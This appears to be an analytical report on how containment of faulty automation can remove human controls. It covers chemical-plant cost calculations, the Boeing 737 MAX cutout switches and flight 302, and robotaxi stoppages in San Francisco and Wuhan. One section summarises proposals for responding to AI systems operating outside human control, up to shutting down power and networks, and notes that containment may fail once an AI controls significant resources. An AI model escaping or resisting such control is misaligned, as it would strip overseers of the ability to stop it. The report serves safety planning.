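Some plants depend on their human-operated controls more than others. If the dosing trip works on 99 of every 100 occasions, operators need the panel only on the hundredth, so losing it is less serious. This holds only if the trip keeps working during containment. If containment cuts a power supply that the trip and the panel share, the plant loses both.

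Containment can remove human controls. The plant's shared account and the cable that also carried alarms are invented, but such arrangements are ordinary. In a real case from aviation, one pair of switches on the Boeing 737 MAX cut off both a faulty automatic function, which was not AI, and the pilots' electric control of the same control surface.

This argument shows that the loss counts, but it doesn't rule out accepting it. A firmer rule follows if, as CISA and its partners hold, humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the physical safety of people and equipment. An operator who loses the panel would then still have that responsibility but lack the means to fulfil it. That seems wrong even if no emergency follows, much as it would be wrong to lock a fire exit on a night without a fire.

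### Adding the lost control to the calculation

The earlier cost calculation needs only one more term. Take an invented chemical plant with the same figures as the online shop. A faulty AI wastes $40,000 of product an hour, and switching it off costs $12,000 an hour. As the plant is wired, the switch also disables the control that operators would use to vent a reactor in an emergency. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance in any hour that they will need the vent, and that being unable to use it would cost $50 million. The expected cost of the lost control is:

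0.001 × $50,000,000 = $50,000 an hour

With the extra term, the full stop costs $62,000 an hour, which makes it worse than letting the AI go on wasting product. The narrow block from the refund example would cost $41,000 even if it were certain to fail, so it is still cheaper than the full stop. Without the extra term, the team would choose the full stop whenever it was less than 72.5% sure of its diagnosis.

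A full stop can still be a good idea, but this switch is a bad way to do it. If an electrician can give the vent its own power supply, a full stop will again cost $12,000 an hour. In the meantime, the plant could station two people at a hand-operated valve. They would cost $500 an hour, which is a hundredth of the expected loss they would prevent, if they can open the valve in time.

The extra term grows with the length of the outage, so a short outage may be acceptable. At the same hourly rate, the expected loss from three minutes without the vent is $2,500. But the risk is unlikely to be constant, because emergencies are most likely around the moment the AI fails, when the process may already be moving out of its safe range. If the chance of needing the vent in those three minutes is 1%, the expected loss is $500,000.

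These results depend on the hourly chance of needing the vent, which no plant knows well. Switching off the AI and losing the vent is better than leaving the AI running only if that chance is below 0.056%. An estimate of 0.1% that is twice the true value would therefore lead to the wrong decision. Records won't settle the matter, because by the statistical rule of three, a plant would need about 5,400 hours of AI incidents without an emergency to show that the chance is that low. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer an action that preserves the control, since that choice doesn't depend on the estimate.

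The calculation also puts a price on injury and death, which some people reject. They may still find the calculation useful for comparing two actions that both keep the control available.

### When the preserved path helps an attacker

Security teams reasonably object that a route kept open for operators may also stay open to an attacker. If an attacker has copied the control-room program's key, keeping that program connected to the pump keeps the attacker connected too. Attackers who know that responders won't shut off the emergency route have good reason to look for it.

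Responders need to preserve the ability to control the process, but not every route to it. As with the shared account, the security team can cut off the control-room program once someone is at the panel. The CENELEC draft similarly protects local emergency actions and says that operators can disable logins where physical barriers control who gets in. Such barriers prevent a remote attacker from using the panel.

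This makes security depend on who can enter the room. An employee with bad intentions can still enter, and a panel without a login won't record who changed the dose. A camera or a second person in the room would help. So would the isolation that ISAGCA describes, in which the firewall blocks all traffic while the essential functions behind it continue.

The hardest case is a plant where operators can control the pump only through the compromised connection. They may have to give up control to remove the intruder. The rule allows them to cut the connection, but if the intruder leaves them time, they should first bring the process to the safest state they can reach and post someone within sight of the equipment.

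### When the manual method is worse than the faulty AI

A faulty AI can still perform better than the people who replace it. Suppose the plant's assistant now gets 2 in every 100 doses wrong, while tired staff working by hand would get 5 wrong. Switching to manual dosing would more than double the errors. The difference could be even larger in a process too fast for anyone to control by hand.

This is sometimes a good argument against switching off the assistant, but it doesn't justify disabling the panel. The rule requires that people can use the manual control, but leaves open whether they should. An operator who keeps the assistant running at a 2% error rate will want the panel even more, to correct the doses it gets wrong.

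The number of errors can also mislead because it leaves out their size. The assistant's two mistakes might both double the chlorine, while the staff's five might each be off by a tenth. A software fault can repeat the same error in every plant that uses the product, while human mistakes are more scattered. CISA and its partners suggest returning to non-AI systems when the AI falls below a performance or safety threshold. It would be sensible to set that threshold by comparing the AI with the fallback as staff actually perform it, including the size of their mistakes.

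An operator may use a manual control to override automation that was right. The same agencies note that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further human error. An operator who has seen three false alarms might respond to a fourth by overriding a correct dose. Giving operators good information reduces this risk. Removing the panel would also reduce it, but then nobody could correct a wrong dose.

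The objection is strongest on cost. Maintaining panels and giving people practice costs money, and for some processes that money would prevent more harm if the owner spent it on making the AI more reliable. But the rule covers only critical controls, whose loss could cause serious harm. An owner who gives one up to fund a more reliable AI is in effect betting that the AI will never need containing.

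### Extreme loss of control

Some researchers would shut down infrastructure if an AI system became dangerous enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It proposes three classes of response to the costly cases.

| Class | Typical measures | Effect on infrastructure |
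|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, automatic kill switches | At most, disruption to a single data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters, breaking up or cutting networks, disabling robots | Significant restrictions |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Widespread emergency shutdown |

Class 2 is meant to stop an AI by removing the electricity, computers and networks it needs to survive. Gruetzemacher expects the resulting damage to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. At the invented water plant, the pump and alarms would also lose power, and this loss of critical non-AI controls would be a known consequence of the plan.

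Gruetzemacher therefore says that the harm that triggers a class of containment should be roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. Class 2 also requires approval at the highest political level and extremely high confidence that the threat is real. Gruetzemacher suggests keeping Class 2 for cases in which humanity is about to lose its power over its own future.

That threshold is the expected-cost calculation on a larger scale, but it leaves out two probabilities. Suppose leaders are 80% sure that the threat is real, and a shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. The shutdown then prevents only 40% of the feared harm on average, so the harm would have to be at least 2.5 times the damage from the shutdown to justify it. The chance of success may well be low. Gruetzemacher cites an earlier RAND analysis by Vermeer that found a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult,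 and acknowledges that high confidence may be impossible to reach quickly. A footnote in the paper suggests that protocols might start a shutdown by default if nobody can coordinate with the people who run the infrastructure. This would be dangerous, because an ordinary communications failure could then trigger a shutdown.

To keep the worst cases manageable, Gruetzemacher wants all large-scale energy systems to retain a physical rapid shutdown that humans control and nobody can bypass by hacking alone. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity in person. The whole plan depends on this critical non-AI control. Gruetzemacher also calls for national reserves of food, medicine and power, so that leaders can order a shutdown without causing a second catastrophe.

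RAND's own advice on loss of control is more cautious. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, with clear escalation procedures and regular exercises. Their main recommendations do not include shutting down power or production. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, which is a problem for any plan that reserves its harshest measures for the worst cases. They warn that containment may fail once an AI controls significant resources, which is a reason to act early, while smaller measures still work.

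These proposals don't weaken the rule for ordinary incidents. A wrong chlorine dose, a bad refund or even a serious break-in at one company falls far below Class 2, so a manager can't cite existential risk to justify cutting off a plant's alarms in such cases.

### Absolute rule or strong presumption

Whether the rule allows exceptions depends on the reason for holding it.

| View | Status of the rule | What could override it |
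|---|---|---|
| IEC's introduction | Close to absolute for essential functions | It gives no exception |
| Part 3-3, as ISAGCA summarises it | Strong presumption | A supporting risk assessment |
| CISA and its partners | Advice covering every AI-enabled process | The operator's own judgement, since the advice is voluntary |
| Human responsibility for safety | Close to absolute | Perhaps the consent of those responsible |
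| Expected cost | Presumption that grows stronger with the harm at stake | A greater expected harm from keeping the control |
| Gruetzemacher | Presumption that gives way in a catastrophe | A verified threat at least as large as the damage from shutdown |

An absolute rule against disabling human-operated controls is hard to defend, because it would forbid cutting off an intruder who holds the only route to the pump, even with staff ready to close a valve by hand. A weak presumption would be too easy to override, because people in the middle of an incident can talk themselves into almost any exception, especially when losing the control carries only a small probability of harm and the harm from the AI's fault is visible on a screen.

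A strong presumption works best if some people apply it more strictly than others. The operator on shift can treat it as absolute and never take an action the plan marks as disabling a critical control. The people who write the plan can allow exceptions, because they have time to work out which control would be lost, for how long, and who would stand in for it. If an incident requires an exception the planners didn't foresee, a named manager can approve it after confirming that the stand-in is in place.

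## One switch for the automation and the pilot's control: the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the approved emergency procedure disabled a control that the pilots still needed. This is the clearest documented example of containment disabling a human control, but it did not involve AI. The function at fault, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software that followed fixed rules. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 stopped MCAS with the switches named in their checklist. They then couldn't correct the tail setting that MCAS had left, and all 157 people on board died.

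### How the tail moves

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the back of an aircraft. A pilot raises or lowers the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels behind the stabiliser. Pilots also tilt the stabiliser itself to "trim" the aircraft, so that it holds its path with little force on the column. If the stabiliser is too far nose-down, they have to keep pulling the column to stay level.

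An electric motor normally does the tilting. Each pilot can run the motor with thumb-operated trim buttons, and automatic systems can run it too. If the motor is off, the pilots can still turn the trim wheels by hand, using a handle that folds out from the wheel. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* describes these as mechanical wheels on either side of the console between the seats.

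MCAS, one of the automatic systems, tilted the stabiliser to push the aircraft's nose down. According to *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, a proposal from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it did this only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and a sensor detected a high angle of attack. This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The purpose of MCAS was to make the aircraft's handling comply with regulations. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single bad sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

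MCAS also bypassed an older safeguard. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, explains on his blog, Satcom Guru, that pulling the column well back on earlier 737s blocked automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing let it override that block. As a result, pulling back, a pilot's natural reaction to a dropping nose, did not stop MCAS.

### What the cutout switches cut

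Two switches between the pilots' seats cut off electric trim. Boeing changed their functions when it replaced the 737 NG with the MAX. Baker and Gates (2019), in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, worked out the difference from flight manual documents after Boeing declined to describe the functions in detail.

| | 737 NG | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Left switch | Disables the pilots' trim buttons | Disables all electric trim |
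| Right switch | Disables only the automatic commands | Disables all electric trim |
| What pilots can still use once the automation is off | Trim buttons and wheel, if they use only the right switch | Trim wheel only |

MAX pilots could no longer turn off the automatic commands without also disabling their own control buttons. They were unlikely to learn this from the FAA's list of differences between the models, because the only change it listed for the switches was their labels.

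### Flight 302

*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022), the final report from Ethiopia's accident investigators, gives a second-by-second account of the flight. The captain, who was at the controls, had 8,122 hours of flying experience, and the first officer had 361.

The take-off run began at 05:37:51 UTC. At about 05:38:44, just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor started to give false readings. It soon showed 74.5°, while the right one showed about 15°. The false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and the shaking continued almost to the end of the flight. The false reading also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings too low.

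The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, at 05:39:23, but it disconnected about half a minute later. By 05:40:00 the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, so MCAS could act. The table gives the stabiliser's position in the aircraft's own units, where 0 is fully nose-down. It was set to 5.6 at take-off.

| MCAS command | Start | Effect on the stabiliser | Captain's next use of the trim buttons |
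|---|---|---|---|
| First | 05:40:00 | From 4.6 to 2.1 | About 2 seconds, which raised it to 2.3 |
| Second | 05:40:22 | From 2.3 to 0.4 | 9 seconds, which returned it to 2.3 |
| Third | 05:40:43 | None, because the power was off | None until the power returned, then two short presses |
| Fourth | 05:43:21 | From 2.3 to 1.0 | None recorded |

The figure of 0.4 comes from SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, and the rest comes from the EAIB. During the second command, the captain said "cut it" and then held the trim button. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and the first officer moved them at about 05:40:38.

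The switches stopped MCAS, so the stabiliser did not move when the third command came five seconds later. But the stabiliser was still trimmed well nose-down, and the trim buttons no longer worked. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds, or about 43 kilograms.

At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it wasn't and offered to try it by hand. The cockpit recorder picked up a click that sounded like a trim wheel's handle folding out, and five seconds later the first officer reported that trimming by hand wasn't working either. The captain then decided to return to the airport.

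At 05:43:04 the captain said "pitch is not enough" and, shortly afterward, "put them up". The recorder picked up another click. No instrument logged the positions of the cutout switches, so the investigators inferred them. The flight data recorder registers trim-button commands only when both switches are on, and it registered two brief ones at about 05:43:11. With the switches on, both the pilots' trim buttons and MCAS could drive the motor again. MCAS's fourth command started ten seconds later and put the aircraft into a dive. The recordings ended at 05:43:44.

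Nobody knows for certain why the pilots restored the power, but the EAIB thinks they were most likely looking for another way to relieve the force on the column. If so, they reversed an effective containment action because it had also taken away a control they needed.

### Why the wheel was no substitute

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces much of the investigators' analysis. Moving the stabiliser by one unit takes 15 turns of the trim wheel, and the stabiliser was 2.7 units from its trimmed position, so correcting it would have taken 40.5 turns. In tests that imitated the flight, people found even one full turn extremely difficult.

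The trim buttons would have been much quicker. The captain's 9-second press had moved the stabiliser about 1.9 units, so about 13 more seconds at the same rate would have removed the remaining 2.7 units.

Air load on the stabiliser made the wheel hard to turn. The EAIB attributes most of this load to the captain's pull on the column, because in tests the wheel was very stiff at 220 knots as well as at 340 knots, about the flight's speed at that point. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, puts more weight on speed. It argues that excessive speed and insufficient trim together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable. Both agencies agree that the crew could not have used the wheel by then.

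Boeing's training manual says turning the trim wheel may take both pilots, but the captain needed both hands on the column. The manual also says pilots may, in extreme cases, have to relieve the air load first. They do this by easing their pull on the column, which lets the nose drop while they turn the wheel. Flight 302 was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield's elevation, and the crew had already heard warnings that they were sinking towards the ground.

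The pilots also couldn't have left the stabiliser where it was. Investigators tried to land in a simulator with the same mis-trim and the switches in the cutout position, and failed.

### Simple or selective switches

Lemme told Baker and Gates that the old switches would have saved the aircraft. With those switches, Boeing could have told pilots after an earlier 737 MAX crash involving MCAS, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, to turn off only the automatic commands and keep trimming with their thumbs. "There's no doubt in my mind that they would have been fine," Lemme said.

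The recorded figures partly support this. The EAIB notes that pilots usually press the trim button for only two or three seconds at a time. With MCAS disconnected, about five presses of that length would have been enough, and the crew had two and a half minutes to make them. MCAS could issue a new nose-down command five seconds after each press if it was still connected.

But the claim depends on a procedure for using only one switch, and no such procedure existed. Boeing replied that it had historically told pilots to use both switches against a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a pilot's command, so the MAX wiring matched what pilots already did. A veteran Boeing test pilot and a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union could think of no procedure that used only one switch, and Lemme acknowledges the same on the blog. So a crew that followed the old checklist with the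 old switches would also have lost its trim buttons. Lemme also warns that the wiring analysis relies on incomplete manuals and diagrams from the internet and may contain mistakes.

Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, argues for simplicity. A pilot pulling with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no state to troubleshoot and needs something instinctive to do. To use a selective switch, the pilot must diagnose the problem, or at least choose correctly between two similar switches. A pilot who mistakenly used only the left switch would have lost the buttons that Lemme wanted to preserve. If the motor itself has jammed or is running away, the pilot needs to cut all its power, whatever sent the command.

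This is the same choice between a narrow action and a broad stop discussed earlier, but with seconds to decide instead of minutes. Moss is right that the first action should be simple, but an action can be simple for the pilot without cutting off everything. Boeing could have kept the selective switches and taught pilots to use the right-hand one first, then the other if the stabiliser kept moving. Pilots would have needed training in that sequence, and it would have delayed their response to a real motor failure. Lemme's more general point seems sound, that any system that adds its own inputs to the pilot's should have its own off switch, but it doesn't show that this crew would have used such a switch correctly.

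### Trimming before cutting the power

The order of the steps also mattered. Boeing told pilots in a November 2018 bulletin, quoted by SKYbrary, that their trim buttons could stop and reverse an MCAS command, but that MCAS might issue another five seconds after they released the buttons. To end the cycle, they had to use both cutout switches. The bulletin noted that they could first use electric trim to bring the aircraft back into trim. The crew of flight 302 moved the switches before the aircraft was in trim.

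The EAIB finds this understandable. It says the note didn't match the checklist's own steps or the training, which taught pilots to use the switches immediately and then turn the wheel. It lists repeated MCAS commands, triggered by false sensor data, as the accident's only probable cause and describes the system's activation as unrecoverable. The contributing factors it lists include the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and training that left out MCAS.

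The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agrees that MCAS was part of the probable cause but disputes that the aircraft was unrecoverable. In comments that AeroInside reproduces, it argues that the aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had used enough electric trim and reduced thrust by hand. The engines stayed at take-off power throughout, partly because the false sensor data had stopped the automatic throttle from reducing it. The BEA makes similar criticisms of the crew but notes that the first officer had little experience. Both agencies attribute the sensor damage to a bird or other object, while the EAIB suspects an electrical fault.

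The EAIB and the NTSB partly describe different moments. Before the cutout, the pilots had a control strong enough to correct the trim. Crews in later simulator sessions felt it was instinctive to use it as much as they needed, but they were not in a real aircraft about two minutes after take-off. After the cutout, the crew had only a wheel they could not turn. The NTSB has a strong argument about what could have prevented that situation, but that doesn't make the wheel an adequate fallback once the crew was in it.

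### A fallback has to work after containment

The trim wheel was unusable with the stabiliser far out of position, the captain's hands occupied and the aircraft flying fast. An inspector on the ground could still reasonably have approved it as an independent fallback, because it needed no electricity, MCAS could not disable it, the checklist named it and the pilots had trained with it. MCAS had moved the stabiliser out of position, and containment, by cutting the power, removed the only practical way to move it back.

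People who plan containment therefore need to assess whether a fallback will work in the conditions the faulty system leaves behind. Before they disable a control, they should also ask what they need to correct with it first. At the invented water plant, a hand valve that turns easily at normal pressure might not move if the assistant has left the pump running at full speed.

This reasoning doesn't depend on what kind of software sent the commands, but the accident isn't evidence about AI systems. MCAS applied a fixed rule to a false reading, and engineers could trace why it acted. The accident can't show how often AI components fail, how an AI agent would behave when an operator cuts it off, or whether responders could tell which of its parts was at fault. One crash also can't show how often containment disables a human control.

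### What changed before the aircraft returned

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the crash. In August 2020 the FAA proposed four design changes, none of which altered the cutout switches:

- **Flight-control software.** MCAS would compare both sensors and switch off for the rest of the flight if they disagreed by too much. It could act only once each time the angle of attack became high, and never so strongly that pilots couldn't control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.
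- **Sensor alert.** Every aircraft would warn its crew when the two sensors disagreed. A software error had left this alert out of some aircraft, including the one that flew as flight 302.
- **Checklists.** Pilots would get revised procedures for a runaway stabiliser and for unreliable airspeed readings.
- **Wiring.** Airlines would reroute the stabiliser's trim wires to meet newer separation standards.

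Commercial flights resumed later in 2020. The FAA had aimed to ensure that safety would not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The software changes make pilots much less likely to need the cutout switches because of MCAS. Pilots who use the switches still lose their trim buttons, but the limit on MCAS should let them hold the aircraft level with the column.

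## When stopping is itself dangerous: driverless cars halted in traffic

A driverless car can stop and wait for help, which the pilots of flight 302 couldn't do, but stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or strand its passengers among fast-moving lorries, and many cars stopping at once can jam a city. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. Unlike MCAS, these cars are AI systems, although in San Francisco much of the trouble came from the arrangements for human help.

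### Off, stopped and safe

A safe state is one in which a process can remain without causing serious harm. Switching off the AI doesn't always produce one. In October 2021, a small rounding discrepancy shut down the driving software in a Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At the invented water plant, a stopped pump is safe only until untreated water reaches the taps.

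The nearest legal term for driverless cars is the "minimal risk condition". *Order to Adopt*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition doesn't specify where the car should stop and concerns only crashes, so a car could perhaps meet it while blocking a fire engine.

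The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard on driving automation should set a minimum for this condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at level 3 of the standard's scale. Level 3 cars need a human operator, but companies present their robotaxis as level 4, which doesn't require one.

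California requires companies to explain how a driverless car makes a controlled stop when it can't reach a minimal risk condition. They also have to report each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The report covers how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

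Moving a stopped driverless car can be more dangerous than leaving it where it is. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A driverless car therefore has to detect what is around it, and sometimes underneath it, before it can determine whether the roadside is safer than the lane.

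Driverless cars can end up out of service in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Event | What happens to the cars | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A car stops itself | One car halts because of a fault or because its software can't decide how to proceed | Advice from a remote assistant, or a person at the scene |
| Remote support fails | Cars that need advice keep waiting, and the others drive on | A restored connection, or more staff |
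| The company suspends service | Nobody can book a new ride, but cars already out are still on the road | A decision to resume |

California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer and brake a car, from remote assistants, who only give it advice or a new goal. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo's remote staff don't take control of its cars, so they can't drive a stuck one away.

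### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco that Saturday. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still while they waited. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

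A queue like this can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. If ten assistants each handle one request a minute and 15 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. Smith points out that handling the queue poorly can add to the delay. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order might have told a car to go while another was still blocking it.

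Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Both could have contributed, since Axios reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

After a hearing on 2 March 2026, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and that the city's first responders removed at least two themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

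The same summary's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be a count of stoppages, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, and Waymo told the paper that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The Assembly committee's figure of 1,593 covers stops of two minutes or more. If each retrieval ended one stoppage, about 96% of the stoppages ended without a retrieval, which suggests that a small share of the stops caused the city's worst problems.

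City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. According to Axios, Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

### Why suspending bookings left cars in the road

A company can stop taking bookings almost at once, because it only has to change its app. This keeps more cars from setting out with passengers, but a car that already has someone on board still has to finish the ride or find a safe place to let them out. An empty car has to park legally or return to a depot, and on the way it may meet more dark signals and send more requests for confirmation. A stuck car stays where it is until an assistant answers or somebody comes to fetch it.

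Waymo didn't cancel trips immediately because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company decided to suspend service around the time it became clear that the utility's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. It then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves to avoid adding to congestion.

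Collecting the stuck cars took longer. Tow truck operators told Axios that they had been towing Waymos for hours. Even if ten crews each needed only 45 minutes per car, they would take about five hours to collect 63 cars.

Suspending service earlier would probably have helped more than suspending it more abruptly. Many more cars would have blocked the road if they had all stopped the moment Waymo suspended service. Waymo could have had fewer cars there when the backlog formed by ceasing to send them into the blackout in the afternoon, but this was harder to see at the time because the cars handled the early hours of the blackout without much difficulty.

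Waymo has since changed how its cars behave in a large outage. Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes the company as saying it can now tell the fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact an assistant. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at the junctions where Waymo once thought the check worthwhile.

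### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan had more than 1,000 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began to receive calls about stopped cars at 8:57 p.m. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars were on main roads, including elevated ring roads. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

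Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. Lu told Zhen Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that nobody answered repeated calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message cited a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

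HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong report that seems to describe the same passenger, adds that the SOS button didn't help while the car was stopped in the middle of the road. When the car drove itself to the shoulder, the passenger didn't dare get out because there was nowhere obvious to walk. Police and an Apollo Go driver arrived after 11 p.m. The car repeatedly warned another passenger, named Zhou, not to open the doors, and Zhou got away only because traffic police happened to pass.

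The same controls worked for someone else. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger who pressed the SOS button after ten minutes and reached an agent within seconds. The agent offered a refund and said the passenger could leave. The passenger opened the door with the button and walked away.

A passenger therefore needs a door that opens, a safe place to step out, and a person who can explain whether to leave the car. In the Wuhan accounts where passengers tried the doors, they opened. Testing only the doors would still have missed the problem, because whether passengers had the other two depended on where the car stopped and on luck.

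Police made a preliminary finding of "system failure" and continued to investigate. As of July, neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not. Among unofficial explanations, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's servers, while NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* relays a report that someone inside the company told the cars to stop. It is not yet publicly known whether the cars stopped on their own or were instructed to.

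China's regulators suspended new robotaxi permits in April without waiting for an explanation of Baidu's outage, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could no longer add cars, start new test projects or enter new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped during the investigation, but its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running. The permit suspension limited how far an unexplained fault could spread but did not address similar faults in cars already on the road. For those cars, regulators asked local governments to review their safety arrangements.

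That review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began to issue permits again. A draft compulsory national standard, finished on 16 June, requires a car to use its onboard systems to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote help. Being unable to do so would be a weakness whatever happened in Wuhan.

### Who can move the car

The people who most need to control a driverless car often have no connection to the company that operates it. A firefighter may need to move one car out of the way, and an emergency official may need to keep a whole fleet out of several streets. Since 1 July 2026, a section of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, has given both of them rights against the company.

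| Who needs control | What the company has to provide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher on the phone | A remote operator who picks up within 30 seconds | The law sets no deadline for moving the car |
| A firefighter beside the car | A voice link that reaches a remote operator within 30 seconds | The link may fail along with the mobile network |
| A firefighter or police officer who wants to move the car by hand | Access to the car's override system, with training | The duty covers only cars that have such a system |
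| An official who wants an area clear | An instruction to the fleet, within two minutes, to leave or avoid the area | A stuck car can't follow the instruction |

The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A company that took 53 minutes to answer would plainly breach the 30-second limits, but those limits protect emergency officials, not passengers, so a passenger in Lu's position would not benefit from them directly.

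California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to manual overrides among the new requirements, but the statute requires access only where a company has fitted an override, so some cars may have none. Heavy commercial vehicles are exempt from both the voice link and the override provision, although the DMV may write separate rules for them.

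The two-minute limit has a similar gap, because a company can meet it while its cars are still inside the area. In its reasons for the final text, the California DMV says it defined the duty as issuing the instruction because commenters had objected that an earlier draft went beyond the statute. The DMV's announcement does say that cars already inside must leave, and that violations may lead to restrictions on the company's permit. That gives the company a reason to get them out, but restricting the permit wouldn't clear the street for a fire crew.

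All of the remote powers also depend on communications. If a power cut or an earthquake takes down the mobile network, an official may lose the telephone line, the voice link and the ability to instruct the fleet all at once. This common-cause failure seems the most likely one in the emergencies for which California wrote the law. A physical override that a trained person can work without a signal is the control most likely to keep working.

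The DMV has tried to cover part of this gap through the plan that each company gives to first responders. The plan must explain how crews can safely approach the car, immobilise it, disconnect its power and remove it, either alone or with the company's remote staff. Disconnecting the power may make the car safe to touch but harder to move, so crews need to know the order of the steps before they arrive.

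### Waymo leaves the freeways, November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company kept offering rides on city streets and continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

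The DMV's rules allowed it to contain the incident before knowing why the cars had entered the zone. It found an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a condition substantially likely to lead to severe injury unless someone restricts operations before an investigation is complete.

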